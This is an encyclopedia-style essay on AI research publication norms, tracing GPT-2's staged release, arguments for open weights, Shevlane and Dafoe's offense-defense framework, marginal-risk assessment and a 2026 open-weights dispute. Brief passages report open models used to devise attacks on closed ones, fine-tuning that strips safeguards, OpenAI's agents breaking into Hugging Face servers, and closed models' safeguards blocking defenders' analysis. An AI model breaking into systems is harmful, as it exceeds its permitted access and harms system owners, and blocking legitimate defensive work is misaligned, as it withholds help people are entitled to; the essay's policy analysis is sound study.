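# Publishing AI research: the offense–defense balance and structured access to models

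## The GPT-2 release and the question it raised

Publication norms in artificial intelligence are the shared expectations about what AI researchers make public, when, and in what form. Researchers are usually expected to put the software behind a paper online, where anyone may run and change it. Since 2019 researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether this custom also helps people who would use the technology for fraud, propaganda or attacks, and over what a developer could do instead. Two works from the University of Oxford are central to the argument. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), sets out a way to judge whether a publication helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent misuse. In 2022 Shevlane described structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that its developer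 controls and never receive the model itself. The dispute began with GPT-2, a text-generating model that the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full.

### What an AI project can publish

Most AI research is experimental. Researchers change something about how they train a model, measure how it does on standard tests, and write a paper. According to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how the field shares its work, they customarily also upload their code to a public site such as GitHub, share the dataset if they built one, and share the trained model if training it again would be expensive. A project can also produce a finished tool, such as a web page where anyone can type a request.

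A trained neural network, the kind of program behind GPT-2 and its successors, consists of code that defines its structure and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. Someone who has only the training code must still pay for that computation, which for a large model can take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. Anyone with the weights can skip this step, run the model immediately on a suitable computer, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. The developer cannot take the weights back once strangers have copied them.

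An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes downloadable models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and other components. She places both near one end of a scale, with closed models, which nobody outside the developer can use, at the other end. Staged release, hosted access through a web page, and access through an application programming interface (API) fall in between. With an API, the model stays on the provider's computers, and a customer's program sends it inputs and receives its outputs. The provider can record requests, limit their number and cut off abusers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. Solaiman finds that more open releases generally make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system but harder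 for anyone to control the risks.

What researchers publish also affects who can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper without code or a working tool is of little help to an unskilled attacker, and it is of equally little help to an unskilled defender. They add that even such a paper often prompts other people to build the missing tools.

### How security researchers disclose flaws

Much of the vocabulary of the GPT-2 debate came from computer security, where researchers had long argued over when to announce a weakness in other people's software. Suppose a researcher finds a fault in the program behind many online shops that lets customers see a stranger's order, including the name and home address, by changing one digit in the web address of their own. If she announces it the same day, thieves can use it against every shop that runs the program, so she writes privately to the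 company that makes it. The company sends the shops a correction, called a patch, which checks that an order belongs to the person viewing it. Some weeks later, the researcher publishes her account to warn any shop that has not yet updated and to help other programmers avoid the mistake.

This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or responsible disclosure, the older term OpenAI used. It works well for software because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, a maker can often produce a patch within weeks, and many programs then install it automatically. The flaw is still published, but late in the process, to allow time for the patch.

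### The staged release of 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write an article or a story by predicting one word after another. In the best-known sample, which Shevlane reprints, the opening described scientists who found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 added a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, named the species, and gave the unicorns four horns. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, reported that about half of the attempts on familiar subjects produced reasonable text, and that results on technical or obscure subjects could be poor.

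The same post said that a malicious user might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam or phishing messages (emails that trick the reader into giving up a password or money). For that reason OpenAI withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, along with the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, and described the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and that other researchers had the skill to reproduce and release the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could release such a model at first, and to give the field time to discuss norms before more powerful models arrived.

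Opinion on the decision split at once. The online magazine The Gradient published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision. The day after the announcement, the site fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). A zero-day is a security flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has had time to fix it. The post argued the case for release because that side had so far had little thoughtful input, but it took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

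In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it called the policy "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each step to study the effects. It published the models from smallest to largest.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
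| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs and a first analysis of how to detect them; the two larger models went to selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and a short statement of the model's known biases |

(The early announcements give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The models are the same.)

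OpenAI released each larger model without waiting for proof that it was safe. In May it reasoned that the medium model carried more risk than the small one but much less than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models. The University of Washington team behind the fake-news generator Grover did so for some months. But two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, and the software company Salesforce released its model CTRL in full straight away. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it depended on other laboratories' restraint, and GPT-2 was cheap enough for many of them to reproduce.

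### What OpenAI found

OpenAI gathered its evidence in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report by Irene Solaiman and colleagues published in August 2019 and revised that November. Part of the work came from partners at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

The Cornell researchers studied whether people believed GPT-2's text. In an early test, which OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In a later survey, people rated the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and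 the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. This is reasonable, but it compares the full model only with the 774-million model released in August. The gain over the 355-million model is 0.84 rather than 0.19, and a developer that releases models in small enough steps can always find that the next one adds little.

OpenAI built a classifier, a program that sorts texts into human-written and machine-written, and it caught the full model's output about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If a detector is wrong about 5% of genuine posts, a site that receives a million genuine posts a day will wrongly flag 50,000 of them. At the accuracy OpenAI wanted, it would flag between 100 and 1,000. Fine-tuning a model made its text even harder to detect. OpenAI concluded that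 detection software needed to be combined with human judgment and metadata, such as who posted a text, when and how.

OpenAI also gave better detection of generated text as a reason for publishing the full weights. Larger models wrote text that was harder to classify, but training a detector on their output made it more accurate and robust. OpenAI conceded that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it.

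OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and generating synthetic propaganda for each ideology. It is unclear how much can be concluded from the absence of known cases, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no record with its developer, and the public had only the weaker versions for most of the nine months. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

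OpenAI (2024) recalled in a comment to a US government agency that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the weights. Its 2019 announcement gave a more mixed account. Other groups had already released larger language models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

### The Oxford forerunners

Concern about malicious use predated GPT-2, and some of the people who had developed that concern were close to the release decision. Shevlane and Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separately weighed openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.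 He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. His main concern was competition among developers. He feared that, over a longer period, shared code and science would tighten the race between them as advanced AI drew near, until no team could slow down for safety without falling behind. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was more clearly beneficial.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and many colleagues, mostly academics at Oxford and Cambridge along with some OpenAI staff, drew attention to the use of AI by criminals and propagandists. Shevlane traces the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 comment by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow, who objected that discussions of AI safety focused on machines pursuing their own goals and neglected people with harmful goals. The report turned that concern into a field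 of study. It treated AI as a dual-use technology, meaning one that can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. For example, a system that finds software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders. The report also called for research into other ways of sharing AI, including risk assessment before publication and central licensing of access. A year later, Dafoe commented on a draft of OpenAI's February announcement, and Brundage co-wrote the May update.

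### Two questions

OpenAI had borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security, where the researcher knows whom to warn and a patch removes the flaw. The risk with GPT-2 was that people would misuse it to harm readers of news, product reviews and email, and OpenAI could not protect those readers by sending them an update. Researchers therefore had to consider separately whether publishing such a model, or the research behind it, gives more help to attackers or to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe took up that question within a year.

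For nine months, OpenAI's critics and supporters argued mostly about whether to publish the full GPT-2 model or withhold it. Staged release only spread that choice over time, since its last step made the weights permanently public. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API and kept the weights. If outsiders can use and study a model they cannot copy, a developer may not have to choose between publishing and withholding.

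## The case for open publication

Long before GPT-2, many security researchers held that publishing a weakness was safer than hiding it. In their view, attackers tend to find weaknesses on their own, and defenders cannot prepare for undisclosed methods. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Debating Full Disclosure* that he preferred a world where he had "all the information I need to assess and protect my own security". In 2019, several teams that had built text generators gave similar reasons for releasing them.

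### When disclosure helps security

Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, noticed that security experts disagreed about disclosure. Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers cite the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when each is right. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing them to a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. The table gives an example of each of the four resulting cases.

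| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The design of an encryption method that many experts will check |
| Military | High | Low | The position of a minefield |
| Information sharing | High | High | A warning to banks about a new kind of fraud |
| Public domain | Low | Low | A street map |

On this account, programmers and soldiers differ mainly because their attackers get different numbers of attempts. A hidden minefield can surprise an army once, and that may be enough. A hacker can attack a firewall, a popular program or an encryption method thousands of times with little effort and learn from each failure. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlighted the model's variable L, which stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack. When L is high, secrets do not last. Surveillance is an exception,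 because people who never notice they are being watched learn nothing from it. An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), also considered how attackers share what they have learned.

Swire examined three assumptions on which the open-source view depends: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it leads people to design better defences, and that it spreads those defences to others who need them. The first often rests on the belief that attackers already know of the flaw. Swire compared this belief to the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect the available information because so many investors are searching for it. Attackers may learn little from an announcement if thousands of skilled people are already probing the program, but they may learn a great deal if hardly anyone has looked.

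Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without attackers finding out too, and when no one has the authority to make them install a defence. An army can brief its officers and give them orders, but the maker of a widely used program often does not know who all its users are.

The likely victims of machine-written propaganda and spam resemble those users. They include newspapers, email services, shops that publish customer reviews, and ordinary readers, and no central authority can equip them all with a detector. This part of the model favours publishing AI research. The argument from repeated attacks applies less well to AI. A hacker can discover a flaw in a firewall by probing it, but nobody outside OpenAI in 2019 could obtain GPT-2's withheld weights by probing newspapers or email services. Advocates of release therefore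 needed another reason to believe attackers would get such a model, and they argued that anyone competent could build one.

### The argument applied to text generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a text generator, to learn how to detect fake news. It could write an article to fit a given headline, date and author. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they reported that the best existing detectors told Grover's articles from human-written news with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover itself reached 92%. They took this as evidence that researchers should release strong generators publicly, since a generator appeared to be the best starting point for a detector of its own output.

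Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, gave fuller reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the danger was small for the time being, because propagandists need text that stays tightly on message, and existing models offered so little control that people would have to do much of the work themselves. The largest version, Grover-Mega, had also cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to build a larger model and would have little use for the team's weights. Defenders did need the weights, because computer security relies on threat modelling, the study of attacks an adversary might make, and Zellers considered Grover-Mega the most effective model of the fake-news threat then available.

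He also considered a compromise in which researchers could query the model through an interactive environment without seeing its weights. He expected this would either fail to prevent malicious use or hamper research into defences. Shevlane proposed structured access three years later, and his predecessor's objection remains one of the main ones to that proposal.

Zellers did not think that every team should publish whatever it built. His team released the code and the smaller models at once, but vetted each researcher who applied for Grover-Mega, and more than 30 research teams received it. He called this vetting slow, and unilateral because his group had made the rules itself. He wanted the field to agree on norms, and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to release a model's weights. Some months later the team published Grover-Mega in full. They explained in the code's notes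 that several other large language models had become public in the meantime, so they saw little harm in releasing theirs.

The detection result supports giving a generator to the people who build detectors, which the team had already done through its vetted list. It gives much less reason to release the generator to everyone. Zellers based the case for public release on the low cost of training and the weakness of the models, but models were bound to get stronger.

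Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, continued to support openness but changed his reasons. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he accepted that they posed dangers but argued that these made openness more important. As in information security, he wrote, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible", so that researchers could expose malicious uses and guard against them. CTRL was designed to give users more control over the text it produced, a feature whose absence from Grover had reassured Zellers. Socher and Zellers therefore relied on partly incompatible judgments of the risk, although both expected access to the model to help people guarding against misuse.

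Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University students, replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to replicate. They trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters and put the weights online. Analytics India Magazine reported in *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* that the students wanted to show that the work did not require an elite laboratory. They also believed that large language models were the best available means of countering generated text, which made releasing one a reasonable defensive step. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had held back for several months.

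*Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, by a programmer with the username ConnorJL, also described training a model of the same size. The training took about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. These efforts show that a few capable people with access to a lot of computing power could repeat OpenAI's work within months. They show less about whether ordinary fraudsters could have done so, since they might have lacked the skill or the hardware. Once the Brown students published their weights, fraudsters could use the model without having to train it, so the replication partly created the easy access it was meant to reveal.

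It also brought benefits unrelated to security. To train their model, Gokaslan and Cohen had to rebuild the collection of web pages that OpenAI had kept private. Other researchers adopted their dataset, OpenWebText, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

Connor Leahy, the programmer behind ConnorJL, later co-founded EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers that trained large models to give them away. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in 2022. Its members argued that safety research on large models requires access to the weights, and at the time a few companies held most of them. They also thought that the states and corporations best placed to misuse such a model could pay to train their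 own.

Researchers did use the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists studies that depended on open models, drawing on a collection by Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the paper's co-authors. One study traced how the components of a small GPT-2 model identify which person in a sentence receives something. Others tested ways to watermark generated text or to stop a model from revealing sensitive information. In another, researchers used open models to devise attacks that also worked on closed ones. Both the makers of closed models and attackers can learn from such work where the models' safeguards fail.

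### Marginal risk

By 2024, researchers had warned that open models could help people write malware, clone voices for scams or make biological weapons, as well as produce fake news. Kapoor and 24 colleagues came from universities, nonprofit organisations and companies, including some that distribute open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They accept that released weights can't be recalled, that their use is hard to monitor, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They ask how much risk open models add to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and older software. They call this added risk marginal risk, and propose six steps for assessing it.

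One of their cases is spear phishing, a scam in which a criminal writes to a particular person under a plausible pretext. A clerk who pays a company's bills might receive an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives a new bank account. In 2023, Hazell argued that language models could help criminals send such emails on a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues compared his paper with their six steps.

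1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly. He described criminals with little skill who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Criminals were sending personal, convincing emails before these models appeared, so an assessor needs to know how common such scams are and how much harm they do. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no broader estimate.
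3. Examine the existing defences. Email services filter suspicious messages, and operating systems try to block harmful software that a victim downloads. Hazell mentioned some defences but hardly analysed how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter catches a polished message as easily as a clumsy one, a machine that writes polished messages gives the criminal little extra. Hazell did not show how an open model would help anyone get past the protections in email services and operating systems.
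5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. They might train an AI system to recognise the scams, for example. Hazell discussed defences of this kind, but not whether the existing ones were robust enough to make them unnecessary.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The argument assumes that existing defences will fail, and it could be wrong if writing the emails was already cheap. Hazell did not examine these points explicitly.

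The comparison shows that better phishing emails need not lead to more successful phishing, but not that the added risk is small. A model might let one criminal write thousands of personalized messages in the time it used to take to write a few, and some would get through even if filters worked as well as before. Settling the question would require measuring how many more victims lose money.

Kapoor and colleagues examined one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six of the risk assessments incomplete. A paper on disinformation calculated how much language models could save a propagandist on writing, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and getting people to read the posts. A paper on biological weapons did not compare a model's help with information already on the internet. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed every step of the assessment.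 The group stressed that the other six studies were not necessarily flawed, but were insufficient by themselves to show that open models increased the risk.

The same method can also produce evidence against openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk. Users could fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular woman, then pass the tuned model to people with no technical skill, and the researchers saw no easy defence. But they judged the added risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. They made that judgment in February 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face. The agents ran on closed models, so the attack does not measure the risk from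 open ones, but it makes an assessment based on the models of early 2024 a poor guide to current models.

The framework puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model's release. An assessor who cannot complete the steps has not shown that the model adds risk, and Kapoor and colleagues advise governments to consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty, if the added risk proves significant. They also want lawmakers to justify any rule that would be costly for open developers to follow. One of their reasons is that they expect open models to speed up science, increase competition and spread decisions about how AI behaves beyond a few companies, though they concede that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Because a release is permanent, a government has some reason to reverse the burden and require developers to show that a model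 is safe before they publish it.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, raises the further objection that small marginal risks can add up. Suppose each new open model enables 5% more people to carry out some attack than the model before it. A developer who compares each release with the last will find a small difference every time, but after twenty releases about 2.7 times as many people will be able to carry out the attack. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for the full GPT-2, and the Grover team published its largest model partly because others had published theirs. An assessor can avoid the problem by measuring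 every model against the same fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, so the objection applies to one way of using their framework and not to its six steps.

### The open letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

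On 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter against restrictions. Its first signatories included 25 companies, among them Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and PPC Land (2026) reported 77 signatory organisations. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, including EleutherAI.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website, devotes more space to economics than to security. The signatories wrote that start-ups, universities and public bodies could build on an open model without training their own or paying a leading laboratory's prices for every task. Customers could keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories also argued that competition would bring down costs and that restrictions might drive innovation abroad. The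 companies asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They also wanted it to pursue unlawful copying through distillation without outlawing the technique, which many developers use legitimately.

On security, the signatories granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. Their answer closely follows the 2019 argument. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and practise against them. If many teams can examine a model, more of them will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can also be stolen or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. The signatories wanted protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof in the same place as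 Kapoor and colleagues did.

A recent incident shows how open models can help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. Providers could reduce this problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but a defender may not have time to apply during an emergency.

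Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did not sign. On 27 July he replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not address the real dangers. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, which legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out.

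Amodei doubted the security claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right about the speed of attack, any help defenders got from a published model would come too late.

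He proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thought the tests would have to be global and that China might agree to them, since biological weapons threaten it too. He did not assume open models would fail the tests, and mentioned research on training methods that might make them safer.

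Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips whose export Amodei wants to restrict, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. But a purely commercial explanation is less convincing because Google and OpenAI signed even though they depend on the same business model as Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted.

The signatories and Amodei all asked for evidence, but disagreed mainly about when developers should have to produce it. The signatories supported testing, but warned against premature restrictions and wanted safeguards to follow demonstrated harms. Amodei wanted mandatory tests first, because nobody can withdraw released weights if harm appears later. But a test that wrongly fails a model would also deny it to defenders. Waiting for demonstrated harm works best where people can repair the damage and close the weakness quickly,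 as they usually can with software.

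## Why AI research may help attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper centers on the difference between software flaws and weaknesses that take longer to fix. They thought AI researchers had adopted computer security's conclusions along with its vocabulary. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but they saw no reason to assume the same of publishing a new AI method. Their framework assesses the security value of a disclosure, meaning its net effect on harm from misuse, and sets aside the research's effects on science and the economy.

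### What each side gains

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. A fraudster could use it to phone a woman in her grandson's voice and ask for bail money. How much would publishing the method help the fraudster?

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual possession, meaning whether an attacker would have had the knowledge without the paper. He might discover the method himself, get it from other criminals, or read about it in another publication. The more likely any of these is, the less harm the paper adds. They then consider how well the attacker can absorb and apply what he reads. This depends on how much the paper discloses and how it presents the material, and on how closely he follows the research and how much of it he understands.

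The paper cannot alert banks, telephone companies and families to a danger they already know about. If they do not know, its benefit to defenders depends on how many more people look for a solution after reading it, whether there is an effective one to find at a price people will accept, and whether somebody spreads it. A family could defeat most imitators by agreeing on a secret word for emergencies, but persuading millions of families to choose a word and remember it years later would be slow and expensive.

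Publication does little for defence unless all of the defenders' conditions are met, but it helps any fraudster who did not already have the method and is able to use it.

Publishing research on a new danger helps defenders only if people then look for solutions, which may not happen. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers about attacks more than papers about defences. The paper accepts that attack research deserves more attention in some subfields, where the main threats are still poorly understood, but adds that once researchers have mapped a threat well, one more attack may be worth less than a stronger defence. If the argument is right, publishing a new danger may attract more people to extend it than to work on stopping it.

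### The Goldilocks zone

Publishing a finding changes what happens only through people who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. A hostile state with a good AI laboratory might develop voice imitation without the paper, while a pickpocket could do nothing with a page of equations. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe call the range of ability between these extremes the Goldilocks zone.

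The form of publication determines whom it helps. A paper alone helps people who can write the program, gather the data and pay for the training. If the code is published too, weaker programmers can use the method, though they still need data and computing power. Releasing the trained weights removes those needs, so the research then helps anyone who can install and run a program. Weights also help some highly skilled people, such as engineers who understand the method but can't afford to train a large model.

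When a paper is published without its model, other people can build tools from it, and these tools let more people use research they could not have done themselves. Some of those people are defenders. A small bank that could not have invented voice imitation might use a published model to test its telephone staff, so withholding the weights keeps them from defenders as well as attackers.

### Five fields compared

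Shevlane and Dafoe tested the framework on fields with very different norms about secrecy. The case for disclosure is strongest for software flaws. A patch is usually quick to write and distribute, and it removes the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe also think attackers are fairly likely to know about a flaw already, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. They therefore consider public disclosure reasonable, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

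Research on how to make a dangerous virus lacks the most important of these advantages, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. The case for publishing is stronger where doctors can develop a treatment within a reasonable time.

By 2020 people had used drones to disrupt airports and attack oil facilities, and no cheap, effective defence against them existed. A drone can strike many points on a large site and reach each of them along many paths, so the owner cannot simply block its path.

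Master-key locks have a weakness that can be fixed, but the fix costs too much. Hotels, offices and apartment buildings often use locks that open with either a tenant's own key or a master key that fits every door. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. The surest fix was to stop using master keys, but building managers find them useful, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

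The last case is nuclear engineering. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether scientists should have published uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. They argue that publication would have increased the power of countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. There is no adequate protection against a nuclear bomb, and knowing how to enrich uranium or build a bomb hardly helps anyone improve the minor protections that exist, such as bunkers.

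Each field's customs about publishing roughly follow these differences. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, guarded its findings more closely than locksmiths or influenza researchers guard theirs, and people who look for software flaws are often more open still. These customs can conflict, as when locksmiths accused the researcher who published the master-key attack of irresponsibility, though he had behaved much as others in his own field did. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that familiar phrases, such as letting users "make decisions for themselves", contain hidden assumptions about the balance. That phrase suits someone who can install a patch after reading about a software flaw, but it offers much less to a resident of a city within range of a nuclear missile.

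### The argument about AI

Shevlane and Dafoe argue in three steps that AI research may resemble the harder fields. First, they note that many misuses of AI exploit social systems, which are hard to patch. Voice fraud works because people trust a familiar voice, and fake reviews work because shoppers trust strangers who seem to have bought the product. A software update can't correct these habits. Changing them may take new laws, new procedures in banks and shops, and years of public warnings, and people would lose something useful if they stopped trusting each other's voices.

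Filtering out machine-made material before it reaches people would be easier than changing their habits, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that detection has limits. A detector looks for differences between real and generated speech or text, and the people who build generators are trying to remove those differences. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 fell well short of the accuracy the company thought it needed, even though its builders had access to the model. A detector must also be present where the deception happens, and ordinary telephones don't have one.

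Their third point is that publication often does little to help defenders. The organisations best placed to protect the public from such misuse are often large firms, including those that run email services and social networks. These firms employ many AI researchers who could find the same insight themselves, so they learn little from a paper that they could not have learned without it, while a fraudster has no laboratory to do this research. Because the argument depends on this difference, it gives much less reason for secrecy against a hostile state that can do its own research.

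This last step is the most open to doubt. A firm that could find an insight may not have looked for it, and may not act on it until customers and journalists know about it too. Publication also reaches local newspapers, small banks and consumer groups, which have no research laboratories. But even if every defender learned something from the paper, the first two steps would still matter, because people who know of a danger may have no good way to stop it.

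Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is tentative and applies to "a significant fraction of cases", which could be well under half. They do not claim that AI research as a whole does more harm than good, and they could not have shown this, because they left out the non-security benefits. For example, a method that imitates voices might also restore speech to people who have lost it, and someone deciding whether to publish it would have to weigh that benefit against any increase in fraud.

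### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how good the defences must be before publication reduces harm. The formula and numbers are this report's own illustration, not Shevlane and Dafoe's.

Let H be the harm that would follow if every would-be attacker could use a finding and nobody built new defences. Let p be the share of attackers able to act before publication, and q the share able to act after it. The difference, q − p, is the Goldilocks zone. Let d be the share of the harm that new defences remove, counting only those the publication prompts.

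Harm is pH before publication and q(1 − d)H after it. Publication therefore reduces harm when q(1 − d) is smaller than p, which means that

d > 1 − p/q.

The table applies this to a software flaw and to voice imitation, with H set at 100.

| Case | p | q | d | Break-even value of d | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 60 | 18 |
| Voice imitation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 30 | 72 |

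In both cases, publication lets 90% of attackers use the finding. Most of them could already exploit the software flaw, and the patch removes four-fifths of the harm. Publication would still reduce harm if the patch removed only half, leaving a harm of 45. Fewer attackers could already imitate voices, so publication enables more new ones, and the new defences are too weak to offset the increase.

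The form of release changes q. If the laboratory published only a paper, q might rise to 0.4 instead of 0.9. Harm would then go from 30 to 32 if the new defences worked equally well, but they might work less well because the people building them would also have less to work with.

The software result depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of attackers could already exploit the flaw. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, an earlier paper by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), contains evidence against a figure that high. It cites the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who claimed that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender. It adds that the most sophisticated study of the question at the time, by the research organisation RAND, supported his claim but did not settle it. Shevlane and Dafoe could still be right that flaws are easy to find. A large program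 may contain so many that attackers keep finding some, but rarely the one a defender has just discovered.

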